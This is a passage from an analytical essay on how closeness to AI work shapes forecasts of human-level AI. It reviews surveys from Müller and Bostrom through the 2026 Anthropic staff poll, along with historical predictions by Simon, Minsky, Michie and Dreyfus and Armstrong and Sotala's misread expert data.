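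This is experience of a job, not of building AI, but it is the closest any of these surveys comes to the sceptics' claim. Experienced workers may notice mistakes and missing steps that beginners don't. Or both groups may be right, because companies give beginners the routine tasks that AI does best and give senior staff the negotiating, supervising and deciding. Only a comparison of people doing the same tasks could distinguish these explanations.

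### Which conference people attend

*Future Progress in Artificial Intelligence* (Müller and Bostrom, 2016) reports a survey, run in 2012 and 2013, of four groups whose involvement in AI work differed. It asked all four for the years by which high-level machine intelligence (HLMI) had a 10%, 50% and 90% chance of existing, using the paper's weaker definition of HLMI as machines that can do most professions as well as a typical person. The first group had attended conferences on artificial general intelligence in Oxford, where most participants did technical work and believed that the field should aim directly at general AI. The second had attended a conference on the philosophy and theory of AI, where most did no technical work and many distrusted grand claims. The third consisted of members of the Greek AI association, all of them published researchers, and the fourth of the 100 most cited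 living authors in AI.

| Group | Replies | 10% chance | 50% chance | 90% chance | Chance of superintelligence within 30 years of HLMI |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| AGI conferences | 72 of 111 | 2022 | 2040 | 2065 | 90% |
| Philosophy and theory conference | 43 of 88 | 2023 | 2048 | 2080 | 60% |
| Greek AI association | 26 of about 250 | 2020 | 2050 | 2093 | 55% |
| 100 most cited authors | 29 of 100 | 2024 | 2050 | 2070 | 50% |

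The last four columns show group medians. The most cited authors put HLMI ten years later than the AGI enthusiasts did, as you would expect from either the sceptics' claim or selection. But the two groups' means were 2072 and 2073, because a few people in each gave extremely late dates. With groups of 29 and 72 people, a ten-year difference between medians could easily be chance.

The philosophers and theorists gave a more surprising answer. Their median date was two years earlier than those of the two groups of established AI researchers, even though Hubert Dreyfus, the best-known philosophical critic of AI, was a keynote speaker at their conference. Dreyfus refused to take part and told Müller and Bostrom that the questionnaire was biased and "a waste of time". If other firm doubters also refused, the median is too early to represent the whole group. Müller and Bostrom pressed 28 people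 who hadn't replied, 11 from the philosophy conference and 17 from the most cited authors, but only three then answered. The two from the most cited authors gave earlier dates than that group's average, so there is no evidence that doubters stayed away in large numbers, though three replies are very little evidence either way.

The groups disagreed much more about what would follow HLMI. The median respondent at the AGI conferences gave a 90% chance that machines would greatly surpass people in most professions within 30 years of HLMI, compared with 50% among the most cited authors. Respondents were answering on the assumption that HLMI already existed, so this question didn't cover how hard it is to build.

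The quoted figure also depends on which groups were surveyed. Müller and Bostrom's overall median was 2040, though three of the four groups had medians of 2048 or later. Attendees of the AGI conferences gave 72 of the 170 replies. Many news reports of "what experts think" in the following years relied on this combined sample.

Two earlier conference polls produced very different forecasts. In 2006, organisers of a Dartmouth College conference marking the fiftieth anniversary of the meeting that founded AI asked participants when machines would be able to simulate every aspect of human intelligence. The audience included the surviving founders, theorists and graduate students. Of the 123 people who answered, 50 said in more than 50 years and another 50 said never. Three years later, Seth Baum, Ben Goertzel and Ted Goertzel polled 21 people at a conference on AGI, who gave even odds of machines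 doing Nobel-level research by 2045. Little happened in AI between 2006 and 2009 that could explain the difference. The 2006 question set a harder test in one respect, since "every aspect of human intelligence" might seem to include feelings, but the difference in who was polled probably mattered more.

### Roboticists, forecasters and the public

Toby Walsh, an AI researcher at the University of New South Wales, compared expert and non-expert forecasts in *Expert and Non-expert Opinion About Technological Unemployment* (2018). He asked 200 AI researchers, 101 roboticists and 548 readers of an online article about AI when machines would be able to do most human professions as well as a typical person. The median date for a 50% chance of this was 2061 among the AI researchers, 2065 among the roboticists and 2039 among the readers.

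Walsh's results are the best survey evidence that experts expect general AI later than other people do. They also suggest that roboticists as a group give similar dates to other AI researchers, since four years is a small difference in a forecast that far ahead. Brooks's very late date therefore looks like his own view rather than one typical of roboticists. Walsh's readers were not typical of the public, though, because they had chosen to read about AI and then to fill in a questionnaire about it. People who enjoy the subject may expect more from it.

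In a more recent survey by the Forecasting Research Institute's expert panel, LEAP, the public gave a later date than the experts. In spring 2026 the institute asked when AI would complete software tasks that take a human expert at least eight hours, with an 80% success rate. The median answer was 2030 among experts, 2028 among superforecasters and 2037 among the public. An earlier round, described in the institute's *Wave 2* (2025), included 277 experts, of whom 63 were computer scientists, 57 worked in industry, 60 were economists and 97 worked at policy institutes. Even if everyone from industry was technical, people who build AI made up less than half of the panel in that round.

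The panel's superforecasters are further from AI work than its experts, but they gave slightly earlier dates for both eight-hour tasks and AGI. Their median date for AGI was 2047, and the experts' was 2050. *The Longitudinal Expert AI Panel* (2025) explains that most superforecasters earned the title by finishing in the top 2% of a year's competitors in a forecasting tournament run by a US intelligence research agency. The tournament's questions were mainly about world politics, so the title reflects skill at forecasting rather than knowledge of AI.

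Closeness to the work made little difference to short-range forecasts. In April 2026, the longest software task that AI could do with 80% success was 1.5 hours. The median forecasts for the end of the year were 3 hours from the public, 3.4 from experts and 3.5 from superforecasters. On 8 May, before the survey closed, METR reported a model at 3 hours and 6 minutes, already past the public's forecast and close to the other two.

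As of February 2026, the median forecast for general AI on Metaculus, which anyone can join, was 2033. That is 14 years earlier than the median among the superforecasters on LEAP, even though neither group consists mainly of people who build AI. The gap comes partly from LEAP's demanding definition and may again partly reflect selection, because people who choose to forecast AGI are probably those who think it worth forecasting.

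Walsh found that non-experts expected human-level machines about two decades sooner than experts did, while the public in LEAP expects less progress than its experts do. Sampling explains some of this difference, since LEAP adjusts its public group to resemble the country and Walsh surveyed whoever chose to respond. Experts' forecasts have also changed since then. The pooled HLMI date in the AI Impacts surveys became 19 years earlier between 2016 and 2024, enough on its own to remove most of the gap Walsh found. Experts may therefore have been more sceptical than the public in 2017 but not in 2026.

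### Inside Anthropic

The widest gap between insiders and outsiders comes from a survey that Anthropic published in October 2026. *The AI expectations gap* (Sacher, Cotter and colleagues, 2026) reports that 91% of the company's staff and 39% of US adults expected AI to be able to make a Nobel-level discovery by 2030. The survey covered 1,334 employees and 10,980 adults in August, according to NDTV's *AI Insiders Far More Bullish Than Public On Nobel-Level Discovery*. The polling company Morning Consult asked another 7,613 adults in September, and the public figure rose to 44%.

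Anthropic's staff and the public had similar views of current AI but different expectations of its progress. TecnoAndroid's *Anthropic, il 91% dello staff vede un’IA da Nobel entro il 2030* reports that about a quarter of each group believed current AI could design, carry out and publish a scientific study as well as a qualified professional. Nine in ten staff expected AI to be able to do this by 2027, and 38% of the public did. Depending on the task, 19% to 40% of the public thought AI would never manage it, compared with at most 2% of staff.

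TecnoAndroid argues that privileged access can't explain the gap, because staff who had seen better models would rate present AI more highly. The argument is good but not decisive, because staff may have answered about released products, and inside access mainly shows them how quickly each model improves on the last. The two groups might also have given present AI the same rating for different reasons, with the public going by headlines and the staff by daily use.

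Sacher and colleagues also asked people how much of their own work AI would be able to do by 2030. The average answer was 28% among US workers and 75% among Anthropic staff. Some of the difference comes from the kind of work people do, because AI can take over less of a plumber's or driver's work than a programmer's. But American workers in computing, engineering and science averaged 33%, and those among them who used AI regularly averaged 40%. Limiting the comparison to technical workers who regularly use AI therefore removes only 12 of the 47 percentage points between US workers and Anthropic staff. The other 35 must come from something more specific to the company, such as better tools, unreleased models, the people it hires or what its staff tell each other.

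Anthropic staff also expected AI research to be automated much sooner than other AI researchers did. Their median answer was that AI would be able to do 95% of the work of developing a new model by the end of 2030, according to IT之家's *Anthropic 内部调查*. The researchers in the AI Impacts survey expected their own occupation to be automated later than surgery. They answered three years earlier and were asked about all of the work rather than 95% of it, but the contrast is still very large. Anthropic staff don't show the usual tendency to think one's own job is especially hard to automate.

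Peter McCrory, Anthropic's chief economist and one of the authors, told reporters that the company is about a year and a half ahead of the wider economy in using AI, so its staff may be seeing what others will see later. Anthropic's staff do report larger gains. On tasks that suit AI, 59% of them said it cut the time to a quarter or less, compared with 26% of US adults who use AI at work. However, Anthropic sells AI, and the company's value depends on what people expect AI to do.

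The survey recorded where people work, so it doesn't separate Anthropic's staff who build AI from its lawyers, recruiters and salespeople. It also can't measure calibration, because yes-or-no forecasts don't show how sure each person was. One prediction can be checked as early as the end of 2027. Nine in ten of Anthropic's staff, who know this kind of work well, predicted that AI will be able to produce a professional study on its own by then, while most of the public predicted that it won't.

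### What laboratory staff and academics remember

Surveys can show that frontier laboratories and universities differ, but rarely why. Field and colleagues asked researchers about the reasons in 40- to 60-minute interviews in August and September 2025. They invited 182 researchers, and 25 agreed. They found seven through a search for papers on subjects such as recursive self-improvement and automated AI research, eight through workshops at two leading conferences, and ten through personal contacts and recommendations from earlier participants. Seven of the 25 worked at frontier companies, and four had previously worked at one. Nine were at universities, including five doctoral students, and the other five worked at other companies or nonprofits.

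Field and colleagues' sample can't show how common any view is, because people who study or discuss self-improving AI were far more likely to be in it. The researchers were looking for a range of opinions, and asked participants to recommend people they disagreed with.

Field and colleagues asked each person whether there was a clear path to AI that could contribute meaningfully to developing frontier models. Most current laboratory staff thought there was and expected steady improvements to be enough. The academics were more divided, and several saw major obstacles that would require new concepts. Former laboratory staff had mixed views. The researchers used Claude to sort the transcripts into these categories, and only one of them developed the other themes, so another reader might place some people differently.

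The two sides agreed on much. Fifteen of the 25 distinguished between coming up with research ideas and carrying them out, and both optimists and sceptics often expected coming up with ideas to be harder for AI. Eleven mentioned computing power as a possible limit. Only two clearly rejected the premise that AI could improve itself recursively. As with Clark and Sutskever, people who named the same obstacle drew different conclusions about how long it would hold AI back.

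Views did not divide neatly by seniority either. A professor said he saw no obstacle to automating the work of a doctoral student, which he thought was largely a search through a vast number of possible settings. A doctoral student doubted that language models could produce ideas that change a field, partly because nobody can reliably recognise such ideas in advance. One researcher at a frontier company expected change to be gradual and criticised the idea that self-improvement will start to work on a single day.

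Participants on both sides explained the divide by appealing to experience, but they remembered different things. A researcher who had left a frontier company said that people inside had watched AI improve every two years and could remember the objections raised each time, which "just turned out to be false". Academics described decades of broken promises in the field.

The laboratory record covers a few years in which almost every measure was rising. The academic record is much longer, but most of the systems in it have little in common with today's. Both records are real, but neither includes an example of AGI arriving. Kahneman's outside view doesn't settle which past cases to use for comparison, and each group has chosen the ones it lived through or learned about from its teachers.

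Participants also said that what people can comfortably say differs between workplaces. Those at frontier companies reported that colleagues regularly discuss self-improving AI and that their leaders encourage these discussions. One professor said that criticism is a sign of competence in universities, and a doctoral student said that raising the subject there risked being "derided for being a bit of a crackpot". A laboratory researcher suspected that academics also fear for their funding. Sceptics replied that laboratories answer to investors and gain from exaggeration.

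These pressures would affect public statements most, but Field and colleagues promised anonymity and still found the divide, so the participants probably believed what they said. Working among people who agree can shape what people believe as well as what they say, and several participants said their colleagues held similar views. Researchers may not notice how unusual their colleagues' views are. In the AI Impacts survey, only 10% of 671 respondents thought they disagreed "a lot" with the typical AI researcher about when HLMI would come, although forecasts ranged from a few years to never.

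Survey respondents who studied in Asia give the earliest dates for HLMI, but a professor from China told Field and colleagues that people there tend to think an intelligence explosion is impossible or far off, and that Chinese companies care more about applications. Both can be true, because machines could come to do every task without a sudden intelligence explosion, and because many researchers who studied in Asia now work elsewhere. One professor's impression is also much weaker evidence than 624 survey answers.

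### Selection and the certainty trough

Selection fits most of these results. It predicts earlier dates at frontier laboratories, as both the Anthropic survey and the interviews found, and participants themselves said that "deep believers" often leave universities for the laboratories. It can also explain why people at AGI conferences expected so much to follow HLMI. The surveys haven't tested its most distinctive prediction, that new recruits should already expect early AGI when they join. Anthropic could test this by comparing new employees with those who have been there for years. If the newest staff gave answers close to the public's, and expectations of early AGI grew with time at the company, learning or persuasion would be a better explanation.

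The certainty trough fits the survey answers less well. If it applied to forecasts, confidence should be low among distant outsiders, high among committed users and lower again among the people who produce the technology. Sacher and colleagues asked about eight tasks, from routine emails to a Nobel-level discovery. The share of people who expected AI to manage at least seven of them by 2030 was 28% among Americans who had never used AI, 56% among those who regularly used it at work, and 96% among Anthropic's staff. Confidence rose across all three groups instead of falling among the producers.

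MacKenzie was writing about trust in existing machines, however, and the staff were no more impressed by current AI than the public were. About three-quarters of the staff doubted that it could do a professional scientist's study. People who know a system's faults may be cautious about what it can do now and still expect those faults to disappear quickly. Many of the company's employees also use their colleagues' results more than they produce their own, and MacKenzie would expect those employees to have few doubts. Separate figures for the researchers who run the tests and the staff who sell the products would show whether the trough exists inside the company.

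## Long-range predictions from 1956 to 2012

Academics in the 2025 interviews spoke of decades of broken promises in AI. The best-known promises date from 1957 to 1967, when a few founders of the field wrongly predicted that machines would match people within a decade or two, or within a generation. But most of their colleagues published no dates, and in a 1972 poll of 67 computer scientists, the largest group thought human-level AI was more than 50 years away.

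### What the founders predicted

The field takes its name from a 1955 proposal by John McCarthy, Marvin Minsky, Nathaniel Rochester and Claude Shannon for a summer workshop at Dartmouth College in 1956. The proposal only partly deserves its reputation for overconfidence. In the passage that Dr. Dobb's reprints, the four men conjectured that people could in principle describe any part of intelligence exactly enough for a machine to imitate it, but they gave no date. For the summer, they expected "a significant advance" on at least one of several problems, such as getting machines to use language, which was still too much to expect of ten men in two months. McCarthy said in 2006 that the workshop had disappointed him because AI was harder than they had thought, according to *What Should We Learn from Past AI Forecasts?* (Muehlhauser, 2016), a review for the grant-maker Open Philanthropy that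 traced many early predictions to their original sources.

Predictions with dates soon followed. In November 1957 Herbert Simon gave an after-dinner talk, prepared with Allen Newell, to the Operations Research Society of America. The two had recently built the Logic Theorist, a program that proved theorems in logic. The published text, *Heuristic Problem Solving* (Simon and Newell, 1958), contains four predictions for the next ten years. The table lists them with the two other famous forecasts of the period.

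| Who and when | Prediction | Due | Outcome |
|---|---|---|---|
| Simon and Newell, 1957 | "a digital computer will be the world's chess champion", unless the rules bar it | 1967 | IBM's Deep Blue beat the world champion, Garry Kasparov, in 1997 |
| Simon and Newell, 1957 | A computer will "discover and prove an important new mathematical theorem" | 1967 | Missed. A program proved the Robbins conjecture in 1996, but a mathematician had posed it in the 1930s |
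| Simon and Newell, 1957 | A computer will write music that critics accept "as possessing considerable aesthetic value" | 1967 | Missed |
| Simon and Newell, 1957 | "most theories in psychology will take the form of computer programs", or of statements about programs | 1967 | Missed, though many psychologists did come to describe thought as information processing |
| Simon, 1960 and 1965 | Within twenty years, machines will be able to do "any work that a man can do" | 1980 or 1985 | Missed |
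| Minsky, 1967 | Within a generation, the problem of creating AI "will be substantially solved" | Mid-1990s | Missed |

Psychologists and mathematicians heavily criticized the talk at the time, as Gigerenzer and Goldstein report. On chess, the people who knew the game made better forecasts. Chess Programming Wiki's *Herbert Simon* quotes someone who had read about the program behind the chess forecast and laughed, "because I knew too much about chess". In 1968 the chess master David Levy bet McCarthy and others that no program would beat him in a match within ten years, and he won the bet in 1978.

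Writers usually cite Simon's 1965 book for his twenty-year claim, but Muehlhauser found it in a text from 1960. He also doubts that Simon meant machines as capable as people, because Simon added that people would keep a comparative advantage in some work, such as operating earth-moving equipment on rough ground. This defence is weaker than it looks, because people can have a comparative advantage in digging even if machines dig better, provided that machines are further ahead at everything else. Simon's claim about what machines would be able to do was therefore bold, and it was wrong. The context does show that he expected people to keep working, and his guess that physical work in messy surroundings would last has proved much more accurate than his date.

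I. J. Good, a mathematician who had worked with Alan Turing on wartime codes, expected that a machine would one day design better machines than itself and set off an explosion of progress. In 1962 he guessed that this would happen in 1978, 16 years away. In 1970 he put the arrival of an "ultraintelligent machine" at about 1994, give or take ten years, which was 24 years away and 16 years later than his earlier guess.

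The founders were the most expert people available, but in 1957 nobody had much experience of building AI. Simon and Newell had been working on it for about two years. Their mistake shows how the first successes in a new field can mislead the people who achieve them, but it can't show how long experience affects predictions.

### The quotation in *Life*

Popular histories often quote an even bolder forecast from Minsky. In a November 1970 *Life* magazine article about Shakey, a mobile robot in California, Brad Darrach quoted Minsky as saying that in three to eight years there would be "a machine with the general intelligence of an average human being", able to read Shakespeare, grease a car and play office politics. Darrach wrote that other researchers thought this a little hopeful and often said they would need 15 years.

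Minsky denied having said it and wrote a long rebuttal. Muehlhauser gives several reasons to distrust the article. Bertram Raphael, a researcher who had spent a lot of time with Darrach, said the journalist described things he had never seen and that many of the quotations were made up or taken badly out of context. Darrach misspelled the robot's name and called Alan Turing "Ronald". He also claimed Shakey could explore the moon for months without instructions, although it could barely get down a straight corridor.

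Minsky's actual view in 1970 is harder to establish. He later said he had agreed with McCarthy that an intelligent machine might take anywhere from four to four hundred years. Muehlhauser found no record of McCarthy saying anything like this before 1977, or of Minsky endorsing it before 1981, so Minsky may have misremembered. A fair list of failed predictions should leave out the *Life* quotation, but it can include Minsky's 1967 forecast instead, which he published in his own book.

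### What their colleagues expected

Shannon, who founded information theory and later helped write the Dartmouth proposal, was less optimistic than his colleagues. At a panel discussion in 1961, he suggested that recognising patterns and translating languages might require a new type of computer, in which no single component has a job that is easy to describe. Modern neural networks roughly fit that description. In 1963 he wrote that machines smarter than people were "a long way in the future", if they ever came.

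John Pierce, who directed research at Bell Labs and said he was no expert on computers, took part in the same discussion. McCarthy told him that his general picture of the subject was almost completely false. Minsky offered bets on what existing computers would eventually be able to read. Pierce answered, "These are nice bets, but how long do we have to wait?"

Most researchers published nothing about dates, so a few outspoken people can give a misleading impression of what the field believed. Donald Michie, who ran the machine intelligence department at Edinburgh, conducted the earliest known survey. *The 'artificial intelligentsia' and its discontents* (Powell, 2023) uses archives to describe how he did it. Michie first tried his questionnaire at a small meeting beside Lake Como in June 1972, giving participants one copy on the first day and another on the last. He then sent it to 67 British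 and American computer scientists. *Machines and the Theory of Intelligence* (Michie, 1973) describes them as working "in, or close to, the machine intelligence field".

Michie published the answers about human-level intelligence as a graph. Firschein, Fischler and colleagues (1973), in *Forecasting and assessing the impact of artificial intelligence on society*, printed a table that appears to contain the same data, according to AI Impacts' *Michie Survey*. Muehlhauser takes these shares from it:

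| Time until human-level AI | Share of answers | Latest year implied |
|---|---|---|
| 20 years or less | 27% | 1992 |
| 20 to 50 years | 32% | 2022 |
| More than 50 years | 42% | None |

The shares add up to 101% because of rounding. Nobody claims that human-level AI existed in 2022, so about 59% of these computer scientists gave dates that were too early. The other 42%, the largest group, have not yet been proved wrong.

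Grace (2015), in *Michie and overoptimism*, takes the median answer to be 50 years, or 2022. If the middle group's forecasts were spread evenly between 20 and 50 years, the median would be about 42 years, or 2014. Either way, the computer scientists surveyed in 1972 thought human-level AI was further off than the AI Impacts respondents did in 2023, who put HLMI 24 years away. Grace also notes that the survey is much larger than the rest of the early evidence. It had 63 answers to this question, while the main collection of published predictions has only eleven others from before 1980.

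Respondents to Michie's survey seem to have had only about five options, so somebody who expected human-level AI in 35 years may have ticked 50, and nobody had to say how sure they were. The survey also took place five years after Minsky's forecast and 15 years after the talk by Simon and Newell. Muehlhauser concludes from several histories of AI that most researchers recognised how hard the problem was by the early to middle 1970s, so some of Michie's respondents may have been as hopeful as Simon in 1960 and changed their minds by the time of the survey. The survey shows that the field as a whole was cautious by 1972, and Shannon's example suggests that some researchers always had been.

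Michie thought that practical work on AI taught people caution. He wrote that a chess amateur can see that grandmaster chess is deep, but nobody is an amateur at finding their way around a room or picking things up. Everyone has practised these skills all their life and forgotten learning them, so they assume the skills are simple. Michie called research in robotics "a swift and certain cure" for this mistake. Yet he wrote in the same article that complete working models of an intelligent system, at the most primitive level, seemed "not very far off".

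### Dreyfus, Papert and Lighthill

Hubert Dreyfus, the best-known early sceptic, taught philosophy at MIT and had never built an AI program. In "Alchemy and Artificial Intelligence", a 1965 report for the RAND Corporation, he observed that research on games, problem-solving, translation and pattern recognition had in each case slowed after quick early success. He thought the slowdowns had a common cause. The programs of the time followed explicit rules for handling symbols and searched through possibilities one at a time, whereas people, he argued, rely on a vague background awareness that draws their attention to what matters, tolerate ambiguity, and tell the essential from the inessential without checking every detail. He compared AI researchers to alchemists, whose early results had encouraged them to continue with a method that could never make gold.

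Seymour Papert, Minsky's colleague at MIT, replied in 1968 with a memo subtitled "A Budget of Fallacies". He accused Dreyfus of misunderstanding the programs he criticised and of mistaking their failures for limits on what any computer could do. Dreyfus had made this charge easy by often writing that something was impossible for a "digital computer" when he meant a computer programmed in the symbolic style.

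The quarrel came to centre on chess. Dreyfus had reported that a ten-year-old beginner had beaten Newell and Simon's program. In 1967 Papert arranged for him to play Mac Hack, a new program by an MIT student, and Dreyfus lost. He protested, correctly, that he had only described the programs of 1965. But his theory, which described fairly well how people play chess, did imply that strong play would need something like human intuition. Deep Blue later beat Kasparov without it, by examining about 200 million positions a second.

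Dreyfus did much better on symbolic AI in general. Researchers found that programs built from explicit rules stayed brittle outside narrow subjects, and they later turned to neural networks, which learn to recognise patterns from examples. Muehlhauser expected Dreyfus's report to be poor but came to think its criticisms were largely correct "for roughly the right reasons". This is an impression, which he doesn't argue for point by point. He also thinks AI researchers hardly answered Dreyfus and often misrepresented him when they did.

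Not every sceptic had a good argument, though. The librarian Mortimer Taube published a book against AI in 1961 that relied on Gödel's incompleteness theorem, a result about what formal systems can prove. Muehlhauser points out that human brains are intelligent without violating the theorem, so it is unclear why machines could not be.

The most damaging critic in Britain was Sir James Lighthill, a Cambridge mathematician. The Science Research Council, which funded university science, asked him to assess AI as an outsider. *Lighthill Report* (Lighthill, Sutherland and colleagues, 1973) contains his survey and replies from four researchers, including Michie. Lighthill saw value in practical automation and in using computers to study the brain, but very little in trying to connect the two by building general-purpose robots. His report led to deep cuts in British AI research, and Powell describes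 how it hurt Michie's funding. McCarthy objected that Lighthill's scheme left out the field's main idea, that researchers can study intelligence separately from brains and from any application.

Lighthill's central complaint was the combinatorial explosion, in which the number of possibilities multiplies as a problem grows until no computer can search them all. Michie agreed that this was the main difficulty and called it the "natural enemy" of everyone in the field, but he thought knowledge could overcome it. His example was DENDRAL, a program that works out the structure of a molecule. For one compound, the chemical formula allowed 11,428,365 structures. Stored knowledge of chemistry and a reading from one instrument cut this to 22,366, and a reading from a second instrument left only one.

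Michie and Lighthill were both partly right. In the 1980s companies built many "expert systems" on the principle that Michie described. One of them, R1, configured orders for a computer manufacturer and was saving the company an estimated $40 million a year by 1986. But each system worked in one narrow subject, and the general-purpose robots that Lighthill had doubted did not appear. Michie, who built AI systems, and Lighthill, who criticized the field, had identified the same obstacle but disagreed about how far anyone could get past it.

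### What veterans said in the 1980s

The boom in expert systems is a better test of whether long experience matters than the 1950s are, because by then some researchers had lived through a disappointment. In 1984 senior AI scientists held a panel on the danger of another one, where they coined the term "AI winter". Drew McDermott, its chair, spoke of "deep unease" among researchers who had been in the field for more than about four years and feared that expectations had risen too high. Patrick Winston of MIT had told *Fortune* in 1982 that he worried about "romantic expectations" that would end in disappointment, as had happened before.

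Danny Hillis remembered a similar change of mood on a smaller scale. When he first visited the MIT laboratory in 1974, AI was growing explosively, and general intelligence seemed like it might be close. By the time he joined as a graduate student a few years later, methods that had worked in simple demonstrations were failing on larger problems.

These recollections, which Muehlhauser collected, are the clearest historical support for the claim that experience makes people sceptical. But the veterans were warning about exaggerated claims for commercial products, and they gave no dates for general AI. A search for published forecasts of human-level AI found only three from individuals between 1971 and 1992. Two came from the roboticist Hans Moravec and one from the AI scientist David Waltz, and all three projected when computers would match the processing power of the brain. If experience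 made the veterans expect general AI later or feel less sure of the date, they mostly responded by giving no forecast.

### Twenty years away

In the 2000s forecasts became common again, and researchers began to collect them. *Forecasting AI Progress* (2022) cites a count of around 1,300 public predictions by 2018, from individuals and surveys. Armstrong and Sotala (2012) were the first to look for patterns in such a collection, in *How We're Predicting AI*. They started with 257 predictions about AI made since 1950, which two researchers had gathered for the Singularity Institute, an organisation concerned with the risks of advanced AI. Of these, 95 were predictions of when human-level AI would arrive.

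Armstrong had to reduce each forecast to a single year. If someone gave a range, he took its midpoint. If someone gave a year with a 50% probability, he used that year, and for a group of experts he used the median. When a forecaster gave a date only for weaker AI or for superintelligence, Armstrong left it unadjusted. Phrases such as "within thirty years" required judgement because they could mean either a range or a deadline.

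These rules made the data easy to compare but left out important information. Predictions of a 1% chance and a 99% chance of AI by the same year would look much alike. The collection also seems to include Michie's survey of 63 people as a single prediction, with the same weight as one person's remark in an interview.

Armstrong and Sotala tested two popular jokes about AI forecasts. The first is that people expect AI to arrive just in time to save them from death. They could estimate the forecaster's life expectancy for 55 predictions, and only 12 of those dates fell within five years of the forecaster's expected death, so this joke seems to be wrong. The second, that AI is always about twenty years away, had more support. Of the 95 predictions, 34 (36%) put AI between 16 and 25 years ahead, a clear cluster, although most predictions fell outside it. Experts' dates commonly differed by fifty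 years.

A date that stays twenty years ahead sounds like an evasion. It keeps the subject exciting and leaves the forecaster safe from embarrassment for most of a career. But an honest forecaster could give the same answer every year if she thought that AI depended on a discovery that might come at any time. Suppose she gives it the same chance *p* each year. Her median date is twenty years away if

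(1 − *p*)²⁰ = 0.5

which makes *p* about 3.4%. After a year without the discovery she is in the same position as before, and her median is still twenty years away. On her view, the chance of seeing no AI in the 56 years from 1956 to 2012 would have been 0.5 to the power of 56/20, or about 14%. That should make her doubt her figure and lengthen her forecast somewhat, but it doesn't make her ridiculous.

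Fifteen of the predictions had already failed by 2012, and Armstrong and Sotala found their resemblance to the others "uncanny". The resemblance is less remarkable than it sounds, because only predictions of dates before 2012 could have failed. A 1965 prediction that AI would take a century, for example, could not be among them.

They also expected experts to forecast badly, for the reasons Kahneman and Klein had given, and they distinguished two kinds of goal. Some need only "grind", a large amount of work of a known kind, and people can estimate fairly well how long that takes. Others need a new insight, which is harder to predict. Mathematicians, for example, rarely try to say when someone will solve a famous problem. Many forecasters calculated when computers would be as powerful as the brain and assumed that AI would follow, which treats AI as grind. Clark makes the same assumption in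 his forecast for 2028 when he argues that most AI research is engineering. He at least defends it, while Armstrong and Sotala found that many earlier forecasters did not.

### The misread column

Armstrong and Sotala's finding about expertise attracted the most attention. They compared 62 predictions by experts with 33 by non-experts. Twenty-one of the expert predictions (34%) and 13 of the non-expert predictions (39%) put the arrival of AI 16 to 25 years ahead. The graphs of the two groups looked almost the same, and Armstrong and Sotala concluded that experts added nothing to a forecast of when AI would arrive.

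That conclusion rested on a mistake. AI Impacts noticed that the published spreadsheet didn't record who was an expert. One column described how each person had reached the prediction, and its eight possible entries included "causal model", "outside view" and "expert authority". The label "expert authority" applied to 62 predictions, and the remaining 33 matched the number of supposed non-experts. Armstrong and Sotala agreed that they had misread the column.

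The "expert" label meant that a prediction relied on an expert's unexplained opinion, whether the forecaster's own or someone else's. An AI researcher who gave detailed reasons therefore counted as a non-expert. Marcus Hutter, who developed a mathematical theory of general intelligence, counted as a non-expert, while Brad Darrach, the journalist who wrote the *Life* article, counted as an expert. Good, Moravec and Rodney Brooks each appeared in both groups because they had explained their reasoning on one occasion and not on another.

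AI Impacts then sorted an edited version of the data by who the forecasters were, and Armstrong calculated new figures.

| Group | AI in 10 to 25 years | AI in more than 75 years |
|---|---|---|
| AGI researchers | 54% | 8% |
| Other AI researchers | 27% | 23% |
| Futurists | 47% | 20% |
| Others | 13% | 50% |
| All | 36% | 22% |

People who worked specifically on general AI were twice as likely as other AI researchers to expect it in 10 to 25 years, and about a third as likely to expect it in more than 75 years. The groups are small, and Armstrong called the data "incredibly sparse". Still, the result is consistent with the survey of conference groups in 2012 and 2013, in which people at AGI conferences gave the earliest median date.

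Closeness to the technical work doesn't explain the differences in the table. Futurists, most of whom didn't build AI, were nearly as optimistic as AGI researchers, while the mixed group of others was by far the most pessimistic. AI researchers outside AGI fell between the futurists and the mixed group. Collins's idea that distance makes people more certain in either direction would fit this pattern, but so would selection, since few people become futurists or AGI researchers if they think general AI is a century away. AI Impacts' *Accuracy of AI Predictions* (2015) guesses that drawing forecasters from an optimistic group makes the median date about two decades earlier, and that using volunteered public statements instead of surveys makes it earlier by less than another decade.

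The correction removes the evidence that experts and non-experts forecast alike, but it doesn't show that the experts were more accurate, since groups can give different dates and all be wrong. Armstrong announced a later paper by the same researchers and Seán Ó hÉigeartaigh in *The errors, insights and lessons of famous AI predictions*. The paper still rated expert judgement about AI dates as poor. It examined five well-known cases, including the Dartmouth proposal and Dreyfus's criticism, and recommended more uncertainty in predictions of every kind.

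### Arguing from past failure

Past predictions give some support, though less than many people assume, to a common argument among people who expect AGI late. They argue that experts have always said AGI would come soon and have always been wrong, so nobody should believe today's experts either.

First, it relies on very few people. Of the 65 forecasts Muehlhauser classified from the same collection, only five came from the earliest AI scientists. Another 18 came from a close-knit circle of futurists who met on mailing lists in the 1990s, and 23 came from a single series of interviews in 2011 and 2012. (He lists the rest as 29, but the total implies 19.) The people who searched for the forecasts came partly from the same circle as the futurists, and machine-learning researchers might have found different ones.

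The founders also influenced one another, so their failed predictions are weaker evidence against their method than independent failures would be. Suppose five forecasters each name a year by which they think AI is as likely as not to arrive, and all five years pass without it. If their judgements were independent and well calibrated, this would happen only once in 32 times (0.5⁵), so there would be good reason to distrust their method. If all five were repeating one shared opinion, it would happen half the time and prove very little. Simon, Newell, Minsky and McCarthy had all been at Dartmouth, and Minsky said in 1961 that he believed Simon shared his view, so their case is probably closer to one forecast than to five.

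People also tend to remember the most striking predictions. Simon's twenty-year prediction appears in many articles about AI, but Shannon's remark that such machines were a long way off appears in hardly any, though Shannon was at least as eminent and was right. Michie's survey is just as little known. Some famous experts of the 1960s were wrong, but it is much harder to defend the claim that experts in general were. Open Philanthropy's *How accurate do long-range (≥10yr) forecasts tend to be* found similar problems with old forecasts on other subjects. Many were too vague to check, few stated how confident the forecaster was, and there was usually no simple method to compare them with.

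AI methods have also changed. The founders extrapolated from programs that followed hand-written rules on machines millions of times slower than a 2015 phone. Today's forecasters look at neural networks that learn from data and can already do a wide range of work. If Dreyfus was right that symbolic programs had run into a barrier, the failure of forecasts based on them is weak evidence about systems built differently.

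This reply needs care because the founders also had a new method and could point to rapid progress. Minsky argued in 1961 that the IBM 704 was solving problems ten times as difficult as it had two or three years earlier. He saw real gains firsthand, as Amodei and Pachocki do now, and could not foresee that they would slow down. Long trends across many tests are better evidence than Minsky had, but they don't rule out a barrier that nobody has reached yet.

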